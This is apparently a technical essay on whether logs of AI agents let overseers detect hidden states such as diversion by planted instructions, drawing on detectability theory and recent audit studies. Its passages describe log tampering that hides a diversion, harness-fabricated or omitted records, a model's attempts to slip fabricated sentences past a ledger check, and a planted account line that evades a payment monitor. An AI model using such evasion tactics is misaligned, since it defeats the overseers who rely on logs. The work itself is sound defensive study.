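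A net is opaque if it keeps a set of secret markings hidden. Masopust and Yin used the same construction to show that no program can always decide whether a net is opaque, even when the set contains only one marking. The earlier proof of undecidability used a secret set that could be infinite. For agents, the secret could be "exactly one agent is running, and it is diverted". No program can determine, for every group of agents that can grow without limit, whether some log would reveal this.

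Weak detectability remains undecidable even when the overseer only has to identify which class the marking belongs to. Zhang and Giua studied this version, in which the designer divides the markings into a few classes, such as "nobody diverted" and "somebody diverted". They also studied instant strong detectability, which allows no waiting period. This property is decidable, but checking it is again EXPSPACE-hard.

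### Limiting the number of agents

Limiting the number of tokens in every place makes both strong and weak detectability decidable. The net then has finitely many markings, which a program can list and treat as the states of a finite automaton. Limiting only the number of agents may not be enough, because if the model also counts waiting messages or unfinished tasks, those need limits too.

The harness has to enforce the limits, for example by refusing to start a 101st agent. Without enforcement, a real run could exceed 100 agents, and the model would not cover it.

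The number of markings is finite but grows quickly with the number of states per agent. With up to 100 agents and two states each, there are 5,151 markings and about 27 million pairs, which a computer can check easily. With 12 states each, there are about 4.4 quadrillion markings. Checking weak detectability takes even more computation, because the observer's estimates are sets of markings.

*Verification of Detectability Using Petri Nets and Detector* (Lan, Tong and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to check strong and strong periodic detectability in capped nets without listing every marking. For each log entry, the method considers only the unlogged transitions needed to make that entry possible. The markings reached this way are called basis markings, and in practice there are usually far fewer of them than markings in total. The method works if the unlogged transitions can't form a cycle.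 The observer can start from any marking the net can reach, which suits an overseer who joins midway.

Designers can find problems early by testing with a low limit on the number of agents. A failure in the small model also applies to the real system if the real agents can do everything the modeled agents can, but passing with two agents doesn't guarantee passing with a hundred. The example net fails even with a limit of one agent, because if that agent keeps reading, the overseer never knows whether the latest read diverted it.

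## Missing, altered and self-written log entries

The examples so far assumed that the log contains exactly what its schema promises. Real logs can fall short of that in four ways.

| Defect | Example with the office agent | How the theory models it |
|---|---|---|
| The schema omits a type of event | Emails to strangers never get an entry | An unobservable event |
| An entry goes missing by chance | The network drops one entry in a thousand | An event that leaves either its entry or nothing |
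| Someone alters or invents an entry | An intruder changes "send outside" to "edit" | An event that leaves any entries the attacker can put in its place |
| Only the harness writes the log | The harness drops a reply, and nobody else kept a copy | The attacker model, applied to every entry |

### Events that never get an entry

If the schema for the two-state agent omits outside sends, the overseer can never reach the estimate {1}, because "send outside" was the only entry that could prove diversion. The overseer still knows that the agent is on task until its first read, but after that the estimate is {0,1} until the next restart.

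A diverted agent can now also send files forever without adding to the log, which breaks the standing assumption that no cycle consists only of unobservable events. A run whose log stops growing meets the condition for weak detectability whatever the estimate is, so every agent with such a run counts as weakly detectable. Zhang's version of the pair test doesn't need the assumption, and the agent still fails it, because the same read can divert one copy of the agent and not the other.

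A live overseer can't tell whether a silent agent is waiting for the user or emptying the folder. Having the harness write a "still running" entry at regular intervals wouldn't shrink the estimate, because that entry can appear in either state. *Auditable Agents* raises a similar problem with phases of a run, such as an approval. If the log has no approval, either there was none or the harness didn't record it. The paper suggests that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary to tell these cases apart.

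### Entries that may go missing

An entry that is only sometimes missing needs a slightly different model. *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems* (2023) gives every transition that can lose its entry an unobservable twin with the same start and end states. *Fault Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems under Non-Deterministic Observations with Output Fairness* (2022) uses a more general function, O(q,σ), which gives the set of entries that event σ may leave when it happens in state q. This set is {σ} for an ordinary observable event, {ε} for an unobservable one, where ε means no entry, and {σ, ε} for an event whose entry may go missing. Because the set can depend on the state, the model also covers a logger that fails only in certain states.

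The table shows which estimates can arise for the two-state agent under different defects. It assumes that the overseer knows which entries are unreliable.

| Defect in the log | Possible estimates |
|---|---|
| None | {0}, {0,1}, {1} |
| Sends never get an entry | {0}, {0,1} |
| Reads never get an entry | {0,1}, {1} |
| Send entries may go missing | {0}, {0,1}, {1} |
| Read entries may go missing | {0,1}, {1} |
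| Restart entries may go missing | {0}, {0,1} |
| Any entry may go missing | {0,1} |

If even one read entry in a million could go missing, the overseer can never be certain that the agent is on task, because it might have read something since the last entry. The strict estimate is no better than if the schema had left out reads entirely. If restart entries could go missing, an overseer who sees "send outside" can't conclude that the agent is still diverted, because the harness may have restarted it since.

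Occasionally losing a send entry doesn't harm the strict estimate, because a send doesn't change the agent's state. The loss does weaken the statistical evidence. In the earlier example, where a diverted agent sent something outside with probability 0.1 per step, twenty edits and no sends lowered the chance of diversion from 5% to 0.6%. If half the send entries go missing at random, the next entry from a diverted agent is an edit with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 95%. Twenty edits then lower the chance of diversion only to about 1.8%. If no sends reach the log, the chance stays at 5%.

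The improved log, which distinguished diverting reads from harmless ones, is also fragile. If the entry for a diverting read can go missing, the estimate is {0,1} after every edit, and it stays {0,1} if the agent edits forever.

Limiting how many entries can go missing in a row does not restore the strong property for the two-state agent, because the log can lose a single read entry and the agent may then never send anything. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) describes earlier work on fault diagnosis that assumes such a limit. The limit would help if a diverted agent had to send something outside at every step. With at most three consecutive losses, the fourth send would reveal the diversion.

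The same paper separates intermittent failures from permanent ones, in which a sensor stops working for good. A logging plug-in has failed permanently if it crashes halfway through a run. To model this, the designer adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the plug-in still works, which doubles the number of states.

Numbering the entries is a simple but partial fix. If the harness assigns each number before the entry can get lost, a loss leaves a visible gap. The overseer then widens the estimate from {0} to {0,1}, because the missing entry may have been a read. If there is no gap, the overseer can keep the original estimates. Numbering doesn't reveal events that never get an entry, because they never get a number either.

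### Detectability over an unreliable connection

In control theory, Zhou, Shu and Lin (2021) extend detectability to these cases in *Detectability of Discrete-Event Systems Under Nondeterministic Observations*, which covers sensor faults and lost network packets. Their strong version requires that the overseer can tell chosen pairs of states apart on every run, whichever entries the run leaves in the log. They convert the system into an ordinary automaton and apply the existing tests to it.

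Zhou and colleagues' weak version requires this on only one run, but for every set of entries that run might leave, so one log that happens to reveal the state is not enough. If send entries may go missing, "read, send outside" followed by endless edits no longer counts as a revealing run for the two-state agent, because the log might lack the send entry. Endless editing without reading still counts. They check the weak version by searching an automaton that combines the system with its state estimates.

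A log that travels over a network can also arrive late. *On Detectability Of Networked Discrete Event Systems* (Sasi, 2017) defines versions of detectability for connections with both delays and losses, including versions for listed pairs of states and for the initial state. Delay alone can leave a live overseer uncertain of the agent's state. If an "edit" entry arrives one step late, the agent may have read a document in the meantime, so the estimate of its present state is {0,1}. An auditor who reads the log after every entry has arrived doesn't have this problem.

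Zhang and Feng (2020), in *Revisiting strong detectability of networked discrete-event systems*, define a new form of strong detectability for logs sent over an unreliable connection and prove that it can be checked in polynomial time. They assume that entries arrive in order, that some may be lost, and that delays are bounded. The new form is strictly weaker than one that Sasi and Lin defined in 2018. Zhang and Feng also give a polynomial-time test for that older form, which previously took exponential time to check and required several extra assumptions.

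### Altered and invented entries

An attacker chooses which entries to remove, so the losses aren't random. *Modeling and Control of Discrete Event Systems under Joint Sensor-Actuator Cyber Attacks* (2022) models an attacker by listing, for each vulnerable transition, the strings of entries that can appear in place of its original entry. The attacker can delete the entry if the list includes the empty string, replace it if the list includes a different entry, and insert another after it if the list includes the original followed by that other entry.

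How much harm altered entries do depends on whether the overseer knows that entries can be altered. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyze both cases for opacity in *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks*. In one of their examples, an attacker can change the entry c to f. A reader who knows this and sees "a, f" can't tell which of two kinds of run took place. A reader who doesn't know this is sure which kind it was, but is wrong if the attacker made the change.

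The two-state agent shows the same contrast. Suppose an intruder rewrites both "read" and "send outside" as "edit". The agent reads a planted instruction, gets diverted and sends out the folder, while the log shows only edits. An overseer who trusts the log keeps the estimate at {0} throughout. An overseer who knows what the intruder can do has the estimate {0,1} after the first "edit" entry. This estimate is less precise than the one before the attack, but it includes the agent's true state.

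An intruder who rewrites the reads but leaves the sends gives the attack away. A trusting overseer sees "edit, send outside" from an agent that, according to the log, has read nothing. No state in the model allows that, so the estimate becomes empty. To stay hidden, the intruder has to produce a log that the agent could have left by itself, which is easy with this agent. Inserting a single false "restart" also hides the attack, because it moves a trusting overseer's estimate to {0} while the agent stays diverted.

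Zheng and colleagues show how to reduce the informed reader's problem to an ordinary one by replacing each vulnerable transition with a small automaton that produces everything the attacker could write there. The result depends on the accuracy of the list of possible changes, which someone has to guess from what they know of the attacker.

*Synthesis of Sensor Attacks for Tampering Detectability of Partially Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) studies covert attackers who alter sensor readings so that a system stops being strongly or weakly detectable. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such an attack, based on the observer. If finite automata can represent both the system and its controller, a least restrictive attack exists and a program can compute it. A log schema that passes the strong test may therefore fail it once somebody can edit the entries. A designer could use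 the same methods to look for the entries most worth protecting.

### When the harness is the only writer

The harness can drop, change or invent any entry in the log before anyone else sees it, which gives it more power over the log than most intruders have. If an overseer allowed for every possible change, every log would fit every run. The estimate would then always contain every state the agent could reach, and the overseer would learn nothing from reading the log.

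Most harnesses aren't malicious, so that assumption is too pessimistic. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens in practice, first by examining sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgments from the source code, quoting a file and line for each. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

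Developers often propose sealing a log with a hash chain, in which every entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added such a chain to a coding harness called aider and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the records were already false when they were sealed.

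They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. An invalid argument can have the same effect. In 19 of 28 cases with GPT-5.5, the records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

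The harness refused these calls, so the records omitted attempted actions rather than completed ones. Attempts can matter a great deal to someone inferring an agent's aim. If a diverted agent asked to read a file and email it to a stranger in the same reply, the most revealing thing it did would be missing from the log. Of 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

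### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could spot false records. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks and took 115 records from the first set of runs. In a copy of each, they removed, changed or invented one item. They kept only the kinds of alteration for which a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, couldn't pick out the copy more often than chance. Readers then saw one record at a time.

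| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 separated the two groups best, but it still missed half the alterations. If one record in a hundred had been altered, about ten in eleven of its flags would be false alarms.

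The three models that read the records did much better at understanding the runs. With the record, they identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% from the final code alone. So the records were informative, and models that got the right answer had good reason to find them convincing. But each model overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of its evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words.

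Omissions made while the harness was writing the record were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it doubted honest records more often than incomplete ones. Both models did well when asked the same question about records with invented sentences. But when Claude Sonnet 5 was asked only to describe what happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

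### Comparing the log with a second writer's record

A second writer is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of what the agent did. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at two points that a harness can't bypass. At one it recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, and at the other it recorded every process the agent started and every file the agent changed. They call this record the ledger.

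A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log. It classed items found only in the ledger as omissions, and items found only in the log as inventions or changes. The program needed a short set of rules for each log format, including exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

In the fairest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed text flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped calls. With only 84 clean records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

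In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After they added more exceptions, it flagged only one clean record. Most of the false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it doesn't appear in the model traffic.

Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabricated sentences that the comparison would miss. None of its 65 attempts with newly written text succeeded, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log did, because the program checked only that the sentence had occurred at some point. After a one-line fix allowed each sentence in the ledger to match only one in the log, the model failed on all 50 attempts.

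A harness can also give the model false information. In one experiment, a program changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the ledger's model traffic also contained the false result. The other half of the ledger had recorded the test process's exit code, which still indicated failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

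The ledger proves little if the company running the agent can rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked for such changes by comparing the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched exactly. Not every provider will keep or release such copies. The study's tasks were also limited to coding jobs of at most seven minutes. Checking an agent that sends email through an outside service would also require an independent record of the emails, such as the mail gateway's log.

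A recorder in the agent's path does not have to slow the agent down much. *Auditable Agents* describes a gate that checks and records every tool call before it runs. The gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

For the two-state agent, a second log recorded at the tools, even a perfect one, would only restore the original log, and the agent's state isn't strongly detectable from that log. A record of the model traffic adds much more, because it includes the text of the document that diverted the agent. The overseer still has to recognize from that text that the agent's aim has changed.

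### Why a valid seal doesn't prove a complete log

Zhao proves that some claims can't be checked from the agent's own records, however careful the reader. Zhao assumes that the people who run the agent may leave out an action but never record one that didn't happen, and that independent writers, such as a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. A "world" is one possible history of the period, together with the records it left.

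An auditor applies a rule that labels a claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable" based on the records. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones. By the same-records lemma, if two worlds have identical records but the claim is true in only one, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule depends only on the records, so it gives the same answer in both worlds, and either definite answer would be wrong in one of them.

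The coverage corollary is that no sound rule can ever answer "supported" if, in every world, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, there is another world in which the agent commits one more violation and its operators leave it out of their log. The records are the same in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second, so the lemma applies.

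Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because the operators can leave the violation out before they seal the log. Even if an outsider holds a copy of the seal, it can expose only later edits. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The seal is evidence that nobody changed the three entries, but not that the log is complete.

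A second corollary applies the argument to approvals. If only the agent's side recorded that a person approved an action, no sound rule can support the claim that a person did, because the same records could always exist even if nobody had approved it.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence. If a policy requires a permission for every external email, one email without a permission is enough to contradict a claim of compliance. But the auditor needs a complete list of permissions, because otherwise a permission might exist but be missing from the list. In another of Zhao's cases, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, so the email's status remains undecidable.

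### One entry, and silence

Zhao's three answers resemble a state estimate, although the paper doesn't make the comparison. For the claim that the agent is on task, an estimate of {0} supports it, {1} contradicts it, and {0,1} leaves it undecidable. An estimate contains two states exactly when two runs with the same log end in those states, as in the lemma.

The two-state agent with unlogged reads closely matches Zhao's result. Its estimate is never {0}, so no log can prove that the agent is on task. One "send outside" entry proves that it was diverted, but a month of ordinary edits leaves both states possible.

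If the schema omits sends but reliably records reads, the result is reversed. The overseer knows that the agent is on task until the first read, but can never prove a diversion after that. This doesn't contradict the coverage corollary, whose premise no longer holds. In the model, only a read can divert the agent, and every read is logged. The absence of entries can therefore prove compliance, but only if any violation would have left an entry.

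The guarantee has to come from outside the harness. If only the harness records reads, it could have omitted one, and the premise holds again. A sandbox that forces every read through a separately run file server would restore the guarantee, as would cutting off the agent's access to outside text, which requires no log.

Proving a violation also assumes that nobody invents entries. This is reasonable for a company with no motive to incriminate its own agent. The assumption fails if an intruder can write to the log, or if the harness invents entries in the way Dai and colleagues tested. One entry proves a diversion only if the overseer has reason to believe it, for instance because the mail gateway recorded the same email.

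### Recovering evidence after the log is gone

Sometimes an auditor has only the text that a group of agents produced, because the log has disappeared or another company holds it. *Auditable Agents* reports experiments with implicit execution tracing, a method that slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key as the agent writes. An auditor with the keys can search the finished text for the resulting patterns to work out which agent wrote which part and where one took over from another.

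The experiments used groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%, and its reconstruction of the order in which agents followed one another scored 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

Results were much worse in a harder test that removed every agent identifier. The method attributed 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, and the alternatives at most 4.2%. With four to six agents, a random guess would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The alternatives scored far below that, so the test may use a stricter measure than the share of correct guesses. Even so, the method's score is weak evidence that an auditor could rely on it when logs lack agent identifiers.

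The method also has to be in place before the run, and it recovers only what left a trace in the surviving text. *Auditable Agents* states that the method can't check compliance with a policy or repair a record that someone has tampered with. If two agents wrote a report together, an auditor might learn which of them wrote the third paragraph, but couldn't tell from the report that one of them had also sent an unlogged email to a stranger.

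## Judging whether a log schema is sufficient

A designer can find many gaps in a log schema before the agent runs, because the strong test needs only the schema and a model of the agent. When a schema fails, the test finds two runs that usually suggest a repair. The procedure below orders published tests to suit agent logs. This use of them is inferred from the theory and is not an established method.

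### The procedure

1. List the pairs of states that the overseer must be able to tell apart, and decide how many log entries the overseer can afford to wait.
2. Build a model that allows everything the agent can do, starting from the harness's code.
3. For every event in the model, write down the entry it leaves. If the entry may go missing, write that down too.
4. Run the pair test. The schema fails if two copies of the agent can go around a cycle with matching logs and then reach a listed pair of states.
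5. If it fails, check whether the real agent could make both of the runs that the test found. If not, correct the model and test again.
6. If the agent could make both, change the schema so that the runs leave different logs, or change the harness so that one of them can't happen. Then test again.

If the schema passes, the designer still has to compare the longest possible wait with the limit from step 1. Passing is also meaningful only if the entries are accurate, which may require a second writer.

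For the two-state agent, the list has one pair, state 0 (on task) and state 1 (following a planted instruction). A designer who can't rule out legitimate emails to strangers has to allow them in state 0 as well, but the schema fails the test either way. It fails for the reason described earlier. Two copies of the agent can edit for any length of time and then read the same document, which diverts only one of them. A real agent could make both runs if the document might contain planted text, so the failure isn't caused by an error in the model, and the designer has to change the schema or the harness.

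### Repairs for the two-state agent

The table adds one change at a time, except that the last row replaces the restarts.

| Change | When the two copies can separate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | At any read | Fails |
| The log records whether each document came from inside or outside the firm | At a read of an outside document | Fails, but the overseer is certain until the first outside read |
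| The harness also restarts the agent within ten entries of each outside read | At an outside read, for at most ten entries | Fails the strong test, passes the strong periodic one |
| Instead of restarts, a separate program gives the agent only dates and amounts from outside documents | Never | Passes with n = 0 |

Recording the source helps only if inside documents can't contain planted text, for example because only trusted staff can write to that folder. The last repair passes because the harness's restriction keeps the agent from ever reaching state 1, and the log contributes nothing to that result.

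Other fields could narrow the ambiguity further. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists retrieval calls, memory operations and messages between agents among the things a log should cover. It also calls for records of what influenced each tool argument. For the office agent, such a record might show that a stranger's address came from a document rather than the user.

It is hard to determine whether outside text has diverted the agent, so the designer can also ask the easier question of whether the agent has read any since its last restart. If the log records sources and restarts, an overseer who reads it from the beginning always knows the answer. The harness could then require a person's approval for every email that the agent sends after reading outside text. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a similar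 rule, which can forbid an agent from sending anything outside once it has read confidential content in the same session.

Some designs log the state directly. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a "meta-agent" accepts or rejects each change that other agents propose to a shared state. It logs every new state with a proof that the change followed the system's rules, and every rejection with the reason. An overseer can therefore read the shared state from the latest accepted entry, but that entry doesn't include the agents' aims.

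### Richer logs preserve detectability

We derive the result in this subsection from the definitions. We call log B richer than log A if a program can turn B into A by going through B entry by entry and deleting entries or fields within them. We assume that the agent behaves the same way under both schemas, that each event leaves at most one entry, and that the agent can't go around a cycle without adding to log A.

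**If an agent is strongly detectable from log A, it is strongly detectable from log B, and the same is true of weak detectability.**

1. Take any moment in any run, and any state that log B leaves possible. Some run with the same log B ends in that state. The program turns both copies of log B into the same log A, so log A leaves that state possible too. The estimate from B is therefore never larger than the estimate from A.
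2. Suppose that the estimate from A is a single state once A has more than n entries. The estimate from B lies inside it and always contains the agent's true state, so it is the same single state.
3. The definition also needs a limit counted in entries of B. If the model has N states, any N events in a row visit some state twice and so complete a cycle, which leaves at least one entry in A. After N(n + 1) events, A therefore has more than n entries. B has at most one entry per event, so N(n + 1) works as the limit for B.

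The argument applies to every run for strong detectability, and to the run that was already revealing under log A for weak detectability. The limit for B can be larger, but only because B may have more entries, and the overseer never has to wait through more of the agent's events.

Without the assumption about cycles, the strong test can favor a less informative log. Suppose log A records only the agent's first launch. The two-state agent then passes the strong test with n = 1, because the log never reaches a second entry. Log B also records reads, edits, sends and restarts, but it fails the test, even though the overseer learns more from it. Balun and Masopust note that the assumption about cycles is very easy to check.

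Swapping one field for another doesn't make a log richer, so a schema that gains timestamps but loses recipients may fail a detectability test that the old one passed. An agent that can read its own log might also behave differently when the log changes, which would break another of the assumptions.

Tallam defines a related property, reconstructability. From any subset of a workflow's records, an auditor should be able to work out a set of possible behaviors that includes what actually happened, and more records should never enlarge that set. Tallam's test program met both requirements on a thousand synthetic workflows. A detectability test checks whether the set becomes small enough to be useful, which neither requirement guarantees.

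### Recording no more than necessary

The result above gives designers a quick way to trim a schema. They first test a schema containing every field under consideration. If it fails, no selection from those fields can pass, and the agent needs a different repair. If it passes, they remove one field at a time, putting it back only if the schema then fails. One pass is enough because a necessary field stays necessary when other fields are removed. For twelve fields, this takes 13 tests, while testing every combination would take 4,096.

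Removing any field from the trimmed schema would make it insufficient, but removing fields in a different order might have produced a smaller schema. Finding the smallest sufficient schema can be much harder. *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems* cites a proof that some sensor-selection problems are NP-complete, so no known method solves all of them in polynomial time.

A recorder can also switch on only when it would be useful. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) gives an example in which observing event b matters only after event a, so the sensor for b can stay off until then. For the two-state agent with sources logged, the recipient of an email matters only after an outside read, because until then the overseer already knows that the agent is on task. Methods of this kind exist for strong detectability too, but Zhang and Giua report that they take exponential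 time.

### Blocking events instead of recording them

When no field distinguishes the two runs, the harness may be able to prevent one of them. Shu and Lin (2013) study supervisors, which monitor the observable events and block some of the possible next events. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for a supervisor to make a system strongly detectable or strongly periodically detectable, along with algorithms for building one.

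A supervisor could allow the two-state agent a read and then block everything except a restart. The overseer would know the state after at least every second entry, but the agent would lose each paper before using it.

Zhang and Giua say that the algorithms they know of for building such supervisors take exponential time because they rely on the observer. Their alternative removes transitions from the system before it starts, and takes polynomial time. They prove that if removing some transitions makes a system detectable, removing more keeps it detectable. A designer can therefore begin by removing every transition that the harness can block. If the test still fails, no smaller set of removals will work. If it passes, the designer looks for a small set of removals that still eliminates every failing pair of runs.

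The agent model has separate transitions for harmless and diverting reads, but a harness can't block only the diverting ones, so the designer must not list them as separately blockable when using this method. Removing a transition can also make the system detectable by stopping the agent. In one of Zhang and Giua's examples, removing a loop makes the system detectable because the ambiguous runs can no longer continue. An agent that stops as soon as its state becomes unclear would also pass, so the designer has to check that the agent can still do its job.

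### Coverage and fidelity

People who design agent logs usually measure something simpler than detectability. *Auditable Agents* defines two scores for how well a log records what happened. The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log preserves, averaged over the actions it covers. If an agent makes 100 policy-relevant tool calls and the log contains 95 of them, each with two of the four necessary fields, coverage is 95% and fidelity is 50%.

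These scores are easy to understand and don't require a model of the agent's states. But calculating coverage requires knowing which actions the log omitted, and that requires a second record or a staged run.

A log can score 100% on both coverage and fidelity and still fail the strong test. The two-state agent's log covers every action, and adding document names and recipients would bring its fidelity to 100% on any reasonable list of necessary fields, but a harmless read and a diverting read of the same document would still leave identical entries. A log that left out every edit would score badly on coverage, but the overseer's estimate would be just as good, since editing never changes this agent's state. Coverage counts all relevant actions equally, so a log with 99.9% coverage may be missing the one read whose absence leaves the overseer uncertain.

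*Auditable Agents* also proves a proposition about rules that a program can check, such as "every external email needs prior approval". Each rule has a set of required fields. If one of those fields is missing from every step that could supply it, the rule is undecidable from the log, however many events the log contains. The paper says the result isn't deep, and the proof is one line, because a rule is decidable only if the log supplies all its required fields.

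The proposition is still useful as a checklist, but whoever uses it has to know which fields the rule requires. A detectability test can help identify those fields because it works from the model. In the first office model, for instance, the order of the entries in "read, send" revealed a diversion even though the log had no recipient field.

Audit detection latency is the paper's closest measure to a detectability limit. It is the time from a violation until the log contains enough to establish it. Latency is measured only on violations that the log eventually reveals, so a log that never reveals any has an undefined latency, not a bad one. The n in strong detectability applies to every run in the model, including runs with violations that the log never reveals.

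The 8.3-millisecond overhead mentioned earlier is the median across 1,000 consecutive tool calls through Aegis, a tool by members of the same research group. The slowest 1% took at least 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

### Are actions enough?

*Auditable Agents* argues that a log should capture policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations, rather than every hidden state of the model.

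There is a good case for this, because an agent affects other people through its actions, and a program can check many rules about actions without inferring what the agent was trying to do. If a rule requires approval for every external email, an unapproved one breaks it whether the agent was diverted or just careless. Actions are also much easier to define than aims, so a provider and a regulator are more likely to agree on what the log should contain.

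The case against relying on an action log alone is strongest when the overseer wants to prevent harm. A rule about emails gives no warning until the agent tries to send one, and a diverted agent may spend hours collecting files before then. Two agents can also take the same permitted action for different reasons. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a schema that records an agent's deliberations as well as its operations and context. Those records might reveal the difference if the agent's written reasoning reflects its actual reasons.

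Detectability requires only that an overseer can infer the important hidden states, and an action log may be enough for that. The position in *Auditable Agents* seems right for an auditor checking compliance after the fact. An overseer deciding whether to let an agent continue also needs some of what shapes its next action, at least the outside text it has read, its stored memory and its current permissions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* found that existing logging methods record permissions and reasoning less consistently than inputs, outputs and running times.

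### What happens when the log lacks approvals

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how far formal rules can get with the logs that researchers already publish. They wrote five rules in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order and timing of events. Each rule requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action. The one for destructive actions is

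□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

which means that whenever the agent takes a destructive action a, an approval of a must have come earlier. The other four cover disabling protections, payments, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

They then replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks such rules. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions in emails and other content. With GPT-4o, now a very old model, at least one rule fired on 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and on 29.3% of 123 benign runs. If 10 runs in 1,000 contained a successful attack, the rules would flag about seven of those and 290 benign runs, so about one flag in 42 would be correct.

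The high false-alarm rate is largely due to the missing approvals. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval, so each rule fires whenever the agent takes the type of action it covers. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill has authorized the payment, but that opening request doesn't count as an approval under these rules. On banking tasks, where payments are routine, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

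Adding an approval field would not have fixed this, because each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, in which users and agents talk back and forth. In 52.5% of those runs, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything.

They also tested what each additional field contributes, using a single rule about payments on the banking tasks.

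| What the log records | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Flags that one planted line removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Also which lookup the recipient's details came from | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Also approvals | No data | No data | No data |
| Also times and states | No data | No data | No data |

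If the log records recipients, the rule can ignore payments to accounts that appeared in earlier account data. The drop from 44% to 24% is from 11 runs to 6, since there were only 25 benign runs here. Across 700 benign banking runs from many models, the same change removed 75 false alarms.

An attacker can defeat the recipient rule by planting one line that is formatted like account data and contains the attacker's account number. The monitor then treats that account as familiar. The monitor can stop this attack by accepting only the answers to lookups that the agent made, but this doesn't work if the attacker controls the tool that returns those answers.

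The second and third rows are identical until someone plants that line, so replaying clean runs would never have revealed the weakness. A pair test could find it beforehand if the model includes an attacker who can write such a line, because a genuine account and a planted one would then leave the same entry.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every log entry have twelve fields: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, the state before, the state after, and trust domain. The trust domain is meant to separate trusted sources, such as an account system, from untrusted text. None of the three attack collections they studied has real timestamps or structured states.

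By the procedure above, this schema would be enough to answer many questions about permissions and approvals, if the harness fills in the fields correctly. It would still not be enough to determine the two-state agent's aim. The source and trust domain would show that a document came from outside, but not whether it diverted the agent. The two runs that showed the original log was insufficient would show the same for this one, though only where the agent reads untrusted text.

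### Objections to the procedure

The test needs only a model that allows everything the agent could do, even if it also allows things the agent couldn't. The harness's code can often supply such a model for permissions, approvals and exposure to outside text. Critics could still object that no faithful model of an AI agent exists, and this objection is stronger when the agent can run any command. If it can fetch a web page through a command that the log records only as "run command", the model has to treat every command as a possible outside read. A sandbox that blocks or records network traffic would reduce this ambiguity. For the agent's aim, the objection is mostly right, because a cautious model will fail the test with nearly any log of actions. The overseer still learns from this failure that the log can't rule out diversion.

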